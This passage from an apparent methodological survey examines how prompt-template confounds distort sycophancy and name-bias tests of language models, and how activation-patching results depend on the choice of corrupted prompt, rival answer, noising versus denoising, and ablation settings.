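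On the 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, moving the instruction from the objection to the question made Qwen2.5-3B give up its correct answer 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The difference between these shifts was significant (p = 0.0059). The choice of template would therefore substantially change a comparison of the models. Over each model's full set of questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave up correct answers more often than Qwen3-4B by about 25 points when the instruction was in the objection and about 48 points when it was in the question.

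The evidence for each model separately is weaker. Qwen2.5-3B's shift falls to 14.3 points and is no longer significant when the calculation includes all 42 questions it had answered correctly. Qwen3-4B's shift of 7.8 points is not significant either. The difference between the models remains significant after correction for the six main hypotheses, but not after correction for all 41 comparisons.

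The two instructions also differed slightly in wording. The version in the question asked for "the single letter of the correct option" and ended with the cue "Answer:". Gupta and colleagues argue that any effect of the wording would push both models in the same direction. This argument isn't strong, because two models that react differently to an instruction's position could also react differently to its wording.

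The free-form experiment avoids this problem by moving one unchanged sentence, SycEval's own request for a concise response. With the request in the question, Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 points. Qwen3-4B's changed by 0.7, and an equivalence test ruled out changes larger than 4.5 points. Position alone can therefore affect the follow rate, at least for one model, but the shifts in opposite directions have appeared only in multiple choice. The move also changed how much the models wrote. Llama's typical reply to the objection grew from 175 characters to 509, and the extra text may have helped it reconsider the objection.

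Gupta and colleagues recommend three checks to anyone who writes a sycophancy benchmark:

1. Read the compared conditions side by side and see whether one names an answer that another leaves out. If so, build the condition that holds naming fixed.
2. Check where each instruction sits as well as what it says.
3. Report harmful and helpful changes of answer separately, because a combined rate depends on how many questions the model had wrong to begin with.

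They developed these checks on a single benchmark, using small open models from two families, and left out the leading commercial models because of cost. How often the same faults occur in other benchmarks is still unknown.

### Facts that the model infers from an edit

A careful reader of the two SycEval templates could have noticed that only one names an answer. Some confounds are not visible in the text at all. An edit can change a single word and still lead the model to infer other facts that the prompt never mentions.

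Political scientists have found the same problem in surveys of people. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines experiments in which respondents read slightly different versions of a story. Two versions are information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything in the story except the feature under study. When a story calls a country "a democracy", respondents may also assume that the country is rich or in Europe. Any difference in their answers could then come from those assumptions.

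To measure the problem, Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. They asked what respondents believed about ten background features, such as the country's wealth, religion and alliances. The questions concerned the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat the features as results of democracy. Such questions are called placebo tests because the edit should not affect the answers, but it affected all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a wealthy, mostly white and Christian ally of the United States.

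The researchers tried three remedies:

- Asking respondents to think of the situation in the abstract made no difference.
- Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength narrowed the gaps in those beliefs and closely related ones, but not in beliefs about religion or oil.
- A story that left the type of government to chance worked best. A gunman shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and democracy continues, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over.

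In this case the remedies did not change the conclusion, because respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version. A failed placebo test means the result has another possible explanation, which may turn out to be wrong.

A language model can infer unstated details from the variable that a prompt changes. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used gpt-4o-mini to simulate shoppers and test how price affects the decision to buy. They varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal level. For a placebo test, they asked the model to fill in what the shopper had paid last time. The higher the current price, the higher the model's figure for the past price, and its figure for a competing product's price rose too. These prices do go together in real shops. But an experiment on price needs everything else to stay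 the same, and a product doesn't seem expensive if the shopper has always paid that much and the alternatives cost more as well.

The simulated demand was implausible. Among 991 human respondents, the share willing to buy fell as the price rose, but in the simulation it first rose and then fell. Describing the shopper in more detail helped but did not fully solve the problem. Stating a competitor's price also has a drawback, because it emphasizes something a real shopper might never consider.

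Gui and Toubia had more success when they revealed the experiment's design in the prompt, which improved the results on every model they tested. This method suits a simulation better than a test of bias or sycophancy. Telling a model that the tester is varying the applicant's name can reveal the purpose of the test, which may change the model's behaviour.

### What a name suggests

Names are the most common case of this problem in tests of language models. To test for ethnic bias, a researcher gives the model two job applications that are identical except for the name, a method taken from studies of human employers. But a name can suggest more than ethnicity. Dafoe and colleagues tested this on people, using a welfare applicant called either Emily or Latoya, and found that the name changed what respondents believed about her work history and childhood poverty. Adding a rating of her as a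 worker narrowed the difference in beliefs about work history, but the name still affected beliefs about her childhood poverty and whether she would have another child.

Models also infer more than ethnicity from a name. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models and reports that Hispanic names led them to attribute poverty to the writer, while Arab and Black names led to negative judgements of character. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models preferred more popular names and names that suggested an older person, a woman or a white person. If the white names in a test are also more popular, popularity is a confound. The number of tokens in a name made no difference in that study, although it would still matter for activation patching, where token positions have to line up.

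A name can even bring in facts about one particular person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave job applicants with thin profiles the exact name of a prominent public figure. Ratings of their suitability for leadership rose by 0.22 points on GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A control kept the first name, and so the same information about gender. The Gemini result held up in a separate sample, but the GPT result was weaker there.

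Testers can sometimes choose names that separate gender from class. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared women with men using Spanish first names without a strong class association, such as Carla and Rodrigo. It also used names that suggest both gender and class, such as Agustina and Agustín for high status and Nayareth and Byron for low status. This works because enough names exist in each group. Ethnicity and class are harder to separate in the United States. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models what they inferred from the names in the test, and the social status they inferred tracked ethnicity. The researchers concluded that no test based on names can fully separate ethnicity, status and familiarity, so they present their results as responses to the combination of all three.

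A model can make an inference when asked without that inference affecting its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this distinction about surnames. A model that links a surname with an elite university may still treat the applicant like any other. A placebo test can therefore reveal a possible confound, but only a further experimental arm can show whether it affects the result.

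Recent studies often find that names have only small effects on decisions. In the test by Morla and colleagues, the effects that held up in hiring were at most about a third of the normal variation between repeated runs, and applicants with white male names scored lowest. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that used names alone in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did. When the effect being tested is this small, a minor confound can have a larger effect.

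### Wording, layout and typos

An edit can also shift the answer without suggesting any relevant fact. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) placed a short story about a walk before an unrelated moral question, then chose a different paraphrase for each of the story's six sentences, keeping the meaning the same. Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability after the original story and "yes" with 99.93% probability after the paraphrased one. The choice of animals in an irrelevant list, or the position of typos, could have similar effects. Each choice had only a weak influence, but the influences roughly added up.

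Boix-Adsera and Tessler searched for combinations that pushed the answer in one direction, so a template written without that aim would rarely be so lopsided. Their result still matters for contrastive tests because a template repeats the same wording in every pair. If one arm has a longer introduction, an extra line break and a more formal verb, these three weak influences could push the answer the same way on every item, and adding items would not cancel them out.

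Wording that both arms share is less of a problem, since it should shift their log odds by roughly the same amount. It can still hide an effect if it pushes both arms close to 100% and the tester compares percentages.

The details that matter are hard to guess. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the three exclamation marks from their version of SycEval's objection did not significantly change the follow rate on any of the three models. Removing the word "CONCISE" lowered the rate by 7.1 points on Qwen2.5-3B and made no clear difference on the other two. A tester who can't remove every such detail can write several versions of the surrounding text and use each one in both arms, so that the details don't change with the intended variable.

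### When the inference is part of the behaviour

One reply is that a model's inferences are part of its behaviour. If a hiring system gives Latoya a lower score because it infers from her name that she grew up poor, she is still less likely to get the job than Emily. An employer who wants to know whether the system treats applicants differently by name has no reason to remove the inference about class, because it is one of the ways the name affects the outcome.

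The reply is correct when the tester's claim is about the total effect of the edit and the prompt contains the information the model would have in actual use. The second condition can fail if the test uses a three-line profile but the real system reads a full application, which might state the applicant's education and work history and leave the model less to infer from the name. Morla and colleagues cite a related result by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias worked in stripped-down hiring tests but stopped working once the prompt included realistic detail.

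The reply does not support a claim about a narrower cause. The model can score applicants with these names lower for reasons other than their ethnicity, such as the class the names suggest. If the model is reacting to assumed poverty, stating the applicant's background might reduce the gap, and poor white applicants might be at a disadvantage too. Dafoe and colleagues add that the effect of race alone is difficult to define, because it is hard to imagine changing a person's race while leaving the rest of their life as it was. They suggest defining the treatment as the cue, such as the name, and studying how the cue affects the outcome.

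Even the total effect depends on the cue the tester used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four kinds of cue for race and found that cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. A result for names therefore may not hold for people who reveal their background through dialect or by stating it.

The reply also fails when the extra feature comes from the tester's template and has no necessary link with the variable in ordinary use. A defender of SycEval could say that a preemptive objection has to name an answer by definition. That would justify reporting the total effect of preemptive objections, but not attributing the effect to timing, because users can also name an answer after the model has replied. When they do, Llama-3.1-8B follows them more often than it follows a preemptive objection.

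## Why a component's importance depends on the pair

The components a search finds depend on the pair of prompts, just as the result of a behavioural test depends on the cue the tester chose. Activation patching measures how much a component contributes to the difference between the model's outputs on two prompts, so a component that does the same thing on both scores zero, even if the model couldn't produce the answer without it.

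### The indirect effect

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score as an indirect effect, the part of a prompt's influence on the output that passes through one component:

S(e, x, x_corr) = E[Y(x, M_e(x_corr))] − E[Y(x, M_e(x))]

- e is the component, x is the clean prompt and x_corr is the corrupted prompt.
- M_e(x) is the activity of e when the model runs normally on the clean prompt, and M_e(x_corr) is its activity on the corrupted one.
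- Y(x, m) is the output measure, such as a logit difference, when the model runs on x with the activity of e set to m.
- E is an average over anything random in the experiment, such as noise added to a prompt. With two fixed prompts and no randomness in the model, there is nothing to average.

The term before the minus sign is the patched run, in which the model runs on the clean prompt but e has its corrupted activity. The term after it is the clean run, because giving e the activity it already has changes nothing. The formula therefore describes noising, so a component that supports the right answer gets a negative score. Many methods for finding circuits measure the opposite change, from corrupted activity to clean.

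The two terms differ only in the activity of e. If that activity is the same on both prompts, the terms are equal and S is zero, however strongly the output depends on e. S can also be zero because the activity changes but the change doesn't affect the output. The tester can tell these cases apart by comparing the activity saved from the two runs.

Méloux and colleagues argue that importance is not a fixed property of a component, because x_corr is part of the formula. They found that importance varies considerably from pair to pair, even within one task. Researchers usually average S over many pairs. The average describes the kind of pair they used, and adding more pairs of that kind doesn't show how important the component would be for pairs that change something else.

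### A model with three components

An invented model with three components illustrates this dependence. Its score is 3a + 2b + 5c, where a, b and c are the components' activities. All three equal 1 on the clean prompt, so the clean score is 10. The table gives the effect of patching each component with its activity from each of three corrupted prompts.

| What the corrupted prompt changes | Effect of patching a | Effect of patching b | Effect of patching c |
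|---|---|---|---|
| a becomes −1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| b becomes −1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| a and b both become −1 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

A tester who used only the pair that changes a would conclude that the output depends on a alone, and a tester who used only the pair that changes b would conclude the same about b. Both measurements would be correct, but each would describe only part of the model.

Component c scores zero in every row because none of these prompts changes it, and it would score zero for any other pair that leaves it unchanged. But setting c to zero lowers the score by 5, more than doing the same to a (3) or b (2).

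Heimersheim and Nanda give a realistic example in which the model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, since both completions depend on them equally.

Normalising the scores doesn't remove the dependence on the pair. When a is the only component that differs, denoising it recovers the whole gap, so its normalised effect is 1. When b differs as well, the corrupted score is 0 and denoising a raises it to 6, so the normalised effect is 0.6. Component a does the same thing in both cases, but the gap is larger in the second, so a accounts for a smaller share of it.

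Measuring a component's importance by setting it to zero still involves a contrast, because zero is itself a choice of comparison. If c equals 1 on every text, its average is also 1, so replacing c with its average doesn't change the model's output, even if setting c to zero does. The average isn't neutral either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Nanda of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a state the neurons never reach on any text.

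### What each corruption traces

For the indirect object task, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a single sentence. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", with the answer "Mary". The table shows only the names, in the order they appear.

| Edit | Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one or more names but keep the pattern | John and Alice, John; or Alice and Mary, Alice; or Alice and Bob, Alice | Where the model represents which names are present |
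| Repeat the other name | John and Mary, Mary | The name and position of the indirect object |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary and John, Mary | The name of the indirect object but not its position |
| Remove the repetition | John and Mary, Alice; or Alice and Mary, John | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Use three new names | Alice and Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

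Repeating the other name and exchanging the names both change the answer from "Mary" to "John", but they test for different information. Repeating "Mary" moves the right answer from the second name in the sentence to the first, so a component could transfer the new answer by carrying either the name or the position. Exchanging the names leaves the right answer in second position, so a component that carries only the position has the same activity on both prompts and scores zero.

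Both of these corrupted prompts still contain a repeated name. A head that detected only that some name had occurred twice would score zero on both, even though it would be essential to the task. The tester would find it by using a corrupted prompt with no repeated name.

Replacing the names with three new ones changes nearly everything the task depends on, so this corruption finds the most components but reveals the least about what each one does. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small edits for exploring a model, and prompts that vary every relevant feature for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. The corrupted prompt is still an English sentence about someone giving something away, so even this corruption finds only the components involved in choosing between names.

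The Colosseum prompts work the same way. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates the components that handle the landmark and recall its location. Patching from the Italian translation locates where the model represents the language but may miss the components that recall the fact, because the model may use the same ones in Italian. Changing "city" to "country" locates the components that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model retrieves. A component that identifies the Colosseum could be decisive for the answer "Rome" but show up only in the comparison with the Louvre.

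### The rival answer

When the output measure is a logit difference, it adds a second contrast, between one answer and a rival answer. Changing the rival can change which components look important, even if both prompts stay the same.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". One component adds 2 to the logit of every city, and another adds 1 to the logit of every word connected with France. Neither component is active on the corrupted prompt.

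| Measure | Effect of patching the city component | Effect of patching the France component |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" minus "Rome" | 0 | −1 |
| "Paris" minus "France" | −2 | 0 |

The city component cancels out when the rival is "Rome", but when the rival is "France" it accounts for the whole effect and the France component contributes nothing. "Rome" is therefore the right rival for studying how the model chooses between cities, and "France" is the right one for studying why it names a city instead of a country.

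Testers often choose a rival answer to exclude components they aren't studying. In the indirect object task, subtracting the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" leaves out components that only make the model expect a name. To find those components, a tester can instead measure the log probability of "Mary" alone, which rises when the model becomes more likely to output any name.

The rival answer also has to suit the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted names are "Alice and Mary, Alice", the right answer is still "Mary", but "John" is no longer in the prompt. Comparing "Mary" with "John" then partly measures whether a name appears in the prompt.

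Another option is to use KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after the patch. This avoids choosing a rival, but as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it also picks up a lot of variation the tester may not care about.

### AND and OR gates

In the toy model, each component adds its own share to the score. When components depend on one another, noising and denoising can identify different ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that receives signals from A and B and is the only one of the three connected to the output. In an AND circuit, C produces the behaviour only if both A and B have their clean activity, while in an OR circuit either one is enough.

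In this truth table, 1 means clean activity and 0 means corrupted activity. In the gate columns, 1 means the model shows the clean behaviour.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | Which run this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Noising A, or denoising B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Noising B, or denoising A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run |

Noising starts from the top row. In the AND circuit, corrupting either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both A and B. In the OR circuit, corrupting one input leaves the output at 1, so noising finds neither. Denoising starts from the bottom row. Restoring one input changes the output from 0 to 1 in the OR circuit but not in the AND circuit, so denoising finds both inputs in the OR circuit and neither in the AND circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusion, although their paragraph on the OR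 circuit twice has "denoising" where they mean "noising".

Their example is an imaginary AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds the neuron but not the head, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace". But if the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head should be enough to recover "Prize". Whether the head is sufficient therefore depends on the corrupted prompt.

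The result also depends on which prompt the tester calls clean. In many pairs, such as two prompts with the names John and Mary exchanged, both prompts are ordinary sentences with a right answer, so the choice is arbitrary. Swapping the labels turns noising into denoising and makes a circuit that looked like an AND gate look like an OR gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which contributions sum as they do in the toy model. Noising and denoising both find all the inputs to an ADDER gate, so they search for the circuit in both directions and sort the connections by which search finds them. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on further training of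 language models, uses the same rule. If one search is stricter than the other, it can miss some ADDER connections, which are then wrongly assigned to AND or OR gates.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss part of each OR gate. Suppose an OR gate has inputs A and B, and a search removes connections one at a time, leaving out any whose removal has no effect. It removes A first and nothing changes, because B is still there. B is now the only remaining input, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, so a faithfulness check doesn't reveal the missing input.

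### Causes that hide one another

An OR gate is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Someone who tested the rocks by taking away one at a time would therefore conclude that neither broke the bottle.

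The problem arises for any method that identifies causes by removing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the best-known theory of this kind is the philosopher David Lewis's, which holds that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis acknowledged in *Causation As Influence* that the simplest version of such a theory fails when two potential causes are both present and either alone would have produced the effect.

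Preemption is a related case, in which one cause acts and a second would have acted if the first had not. In the encyclopedia's example, one of two assassins holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are like the second assassin, since they take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. Patching one head at a time misses the backups and understates the main heads' effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6.

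It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can still be detected. Chen and colleagues have since reported OR gates in real circuits, typically linking backup paths for the same function. But their sorting rule doesn't distinguish two paths that are active together from a main path and its backup.

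The choice of prompts can make two components look redundant when they have different functions. In another of Mueller's examples, one component detects geographical terms, a second detects political terms, and both make the model more likely to name a country. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, patching either component may have almost no effect. The first component's effect would be visible if the corrupted prompt changed only the geographical terms and the political terms weren't enough to determine the answer on their own.

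Testing sets of components together would also find redundant causes, but the number of sets grows too fast to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Mueller suggests using more varied data and testing in both directions, so that a component counts as a cause if removing its activity stops the behaviour or adding it produces the behaviour.

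### Causes that do not add up to a chain

Even if patching A changes B and patching B changes the answer, A may not matter for the answer. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker. But the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would also have survived if it had never moved.

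The same thing can happen in a model whose score is B − A, where B copies the activity of A. Suppose A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean score is 1 − 1 = 0. Patching A to 0 also changes B to 0, so A's two routes to the output cancel out and the score stays at 0. Patching only B changes the score to 0 − 1 = −1. Only B has a measured effect, even though A completely determines B.

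Mueller describes conditions under which, if B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output also depends on A. In one sufficient set of conditions, A can put B into every possible state, and every route from A to the output passes through B. The whole residual stream after a layer can be such a bottleneck, but a single head usually can't, because information can go around it.

A circuit can therefore leave out components that help produce one of its own parts. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". Their circuit included a layer 3 feature (a pattern of activity that seems to represent one concept) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit had no connections leading into this feature, so it didn't show how the model computed the feature from the text.

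Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring the activity of that feature instead of the logit difference between two next words. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. These components affect whether the feature becomes active, but the search based on the logit difference had not found them.

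### Why P rather than Q

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar dependence in ordinary explanations. Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question always has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q stands for one or more alternatives. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a piece of copper that burned green. One can ask why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not burning, or why this piece burned rather than another. These questions have different answers, so "Why did the copper burn green?" is ambiguous until the alternative is clear.

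Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not, but India's lack of food reserves might. On Lipton's account, a cause explains a contrast if it is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. The indirect-effect formula imposes a similar condition, since a component can have a nonzero score only if its activity differs between the prompts.

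The foil also determines what stays fixed. Lipton points out that every similarity between the two cases is held constant, including similarities nobody has noticed. In the same way, a corrupted prompt holds constant everything it shares with the clean one. But any unnoticed difference between the prompts can also affect the result, which is how template confounds arise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), some philosophers think causation itself involves contrasts. In Jonathan Schaffer's version, a causal claim has four parts, "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". A patching result fits this form. The component's clean activity, rather than its corrupted activity, causes the model to favour "Paris" rather than "Rome". The claim is incomplete without both the corrupted activity and the rival answer.

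Some philosophers reject the idea that every explanation needs a contrast. Shan describes an argument by Paul Markwick that a person may want to know why the flame was green without wondering why it wasn't some other colour. Likewise, a researcher may want to know why a model answers "Paris" without comparing it with another answer.

Lipton finds such questions difficult because an event can fail to happen in many ways, so it is unclear what else would have been different. An experimenter who removes a component faces a practical version of this problem, because something has to replace the component's activity. The result can depend on whether the replacement is zero, the average activity or the activity on another prompt.

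Lipton also shows why a specific contrast is often more useful. If a car produces thick black smoke, many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running. Removing one of them might stop the smoke only by stopping the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Setting c to zero in the toy model, like cutting off the car's fuel, has a large effect but doesn't help explain why the score differs between two prompts that both leave c at 1.

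### Whether this makes the results arbitrary

If importance depends on the pair, a tester may seem able to make any component look important by choosing suitable prompts. According to the encyclopedia, some people similarly worry that causation loses objectivity when a theory makes it relative to a description, a model or a set of default states.

Once the tester has chosen a pair, the model determines the score. In the toy model, patching component a with its activity from a prompt that sets it to −1 changes the score by −6, whatever the tester hoped to find. Méloux and colleagues note that the effect can be computed exactly once the input and its corruption are fixed. Two testers who get different results from different pairs don't contradict each other, because each has correctly answered a narrower question than "Which component matters?"

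The results from different pairs must also be consistent, even when they pick out different components as important, because each measures part of the same mechanism. Changing a from 1 to −1 lowers the score by 6, so each unit of a contributes 3. The pair for b gives 2 in the same way, and a pair that changed c from 1 to −1 would lower the score by 10, giving 5. If the components add up, these three results give the formula 3a + 2b + 5c, which predicts the result of every other pair.

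Shan describes a similar view from Victor Gijsbers, in which a contrastive explanation of an event is partial and a full one would cover every possible contrast. Gijsbers accepts that nobody gives a full explanation in practice. Explanations of real models are further from complete than those of the toy model, because the effect of one component in an AND or OR gate depends on the state of another. Testing each component separately is then not enough.

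This defence applies only to claims that state the contrast. In the toy model, component a accounts for the whole difference on this pair, but it does not produce the score, although the same experiment might seem to show that it does. A phrase like "the circuit for indirect object identification" can lead to the same mistake, because it omits the corrupted prompts and the rival answer that the researchers used to find the circuit.

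A result can also be accurate but measure something the tester didn't intend. For example, if the prompts also differ in length, patching can find components that respond to length. With random noise, it is harder to decide what to measure. Méloux and colleagues point out that changing the amount of noise changes whether the experiment measures the effect of a small deviation in the input or a large one. Each amount gives an objective result, but a tester who wants to know how the model distinguishes Paris from Rome may have no reason to prefer one amount to another.

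## What happens when the corrupted prompt is changed

Several research groups have changed the corrupted prompt, or whatever else supplies the replacement activity, and checked whether the same components still look important.

### Random noise against swapped words

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study, which they describe as the first systematic one of its kind, compares swapping a prompt's key words for similar ones with adding random noise to those words' embeddings. The noise was about three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings.

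Zhang and Nanda first tested how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts. They used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that models recall such facts in MLP layers in the early middle of the network, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activity of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped words instead. They found the same pattern when they restored other numbers of layers together, with the noise peak between two and five times as high as the peak from swapped words.

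The peak also depended on restoring several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, with either kind of corruption, they found a weak peak or none in the middle layers. Restoring a group of layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. The two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. A tester therefore can't correct a result obtained with noise by scaling it down.

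Zhang and Nanda also searched for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", they corrupted only the second "John", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise. They patched each head in turn, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and flagged heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows where the two methods disagreed.

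| Measure | Flagged only with swapped names | Flagged only with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | None | One duplicate token head |
| Probability of the right name | One S-inhibition head and one name mover head | Two duplicate token heads and one negative name mover head |
| KL divergence | One S-inhibition head and one name mover head | One duplicate token head |

A negative name mover head lowers the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda measure the logit difference, the two methods disagree about only one head, so much of the inconsistency comes from combining noise with the other measures. Both methods also missed at least two of the three main name mover heads on every measure they used.

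The disagreement was larger on a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The swap replaced "45" with "01". When the effect was measured by logit difference, swapping identified five heads and noise identified eight, with only three in common. Four of the five heads found by swapping also appear in circuits previously found for this task, while the results with noise were scattered across the model.

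### Why noise can give a different answer

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual computation because the input is unfamiliar. The patched run may then show how a disrupted model recovers rather than how the model normally does the task.

Their evidence comes from the attention of the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the second "John" was changed to "Mary", they still favoured the correct name, which was now "John". With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, with 0.26 on the originally correct name and 0.21 on the other.

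This even split also has a simpler explanation. Noise hides which name occurs twice, so the prompt gives no basis for favouring either name. The split could therefore come from a mechanism that is working normally on an ambiguous sentence.

The patching results are harder to explain this way. Restoring the clean activity of the S-inhibition heads should steer the name mover heads away from the wrong name. With swapped names, this fully restored the logit difference (a normalised effect of 1.04). With noise, the effect was only 0.49, and the name mover heads' attention did not return to normal. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise also reaches these heads by other routes.

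A duplicate token head in the first layer also had a score with the wrong sign. On clean prompts, it helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first. With noise added, this attention largely disappeared, and the head scored as harmful on both probability and KL divergence. Noise is likely to disrupt this head because it reads the noisy embedding almost directly.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping words whenever possible. They would use noise only when no similar word exists or the tokens can't be aligned.

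### Corrupting a different word

Which word is corrupted can matter even more than whether the corruption uses noise or swapping. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for heads, this time corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John". Most combinations of corruption method and measure now found all three main name mover heads. None found any S-inhibition heads, although corrupting the second "John" had found most of them.

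The first corruption moves the repetition and the second changes which names are available to copy, so each reveals different heads. The circuit needs both groups, so a tester who used only one corruption would find only part of it.

The corrupted prompt also limits what some measures can detect. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second name, the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. Restoring a harmful head's activity should lower this probability further, but by at most 0.03, because probabilities can't be negative. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was a decrease of 0.027, and one of the two negative name mover heads did not reach it. With noise, the probability was 0.13, which left more room for a decrease, and the search flagged both heads. With three unrelated names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the search flagged neither. The logit difference has no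 such lower limit and still revealed both heads.

### Replacing everything outside a circuit

Corrupted activity is also used to test a finished circuit, because everything outside the circuit needs some replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how faithfulness scores depend on this procedure, which researchers call ablation. They break an ablation down into six choices:

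- **Level of detail.** The tester can divide the model into layers, heads, neurons or smaller features.
- **Part replaced.** The tester can replace a component's whole output, only what it sends along one connection, or only what travels along one complete path through the model.
- **Replacement activity.** It can be zero, an average over many prompts, activity from a noisy prompt, or activity from another ordinary prompt.
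- **Token positions.** The tester can treat a component as inside the circuit at every token or only at the tokens where the circuit uses it.
- **Direction.** The tester can use noising or denoising.
- **Target.** The tester can intervene on the circuit itself or on everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices. They then retested the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. The original test replaced the whole output of each head outside the circuit, although the circuit was a set of connections. Replacing connections instead gave much higher scores. When they also limited the test to the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues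 find this worrying because this version of the test matches the claimed circuit most closely.

Scores were also lower when the replacement activity came from a single sentence with three unrelated names than when it was averaged over many such sentences. The difference was statistically significant for replacements of whole heads but not of connections. Averaging over larger samples gave higher scores. Wang and colleagues had used about seven sentences per template.

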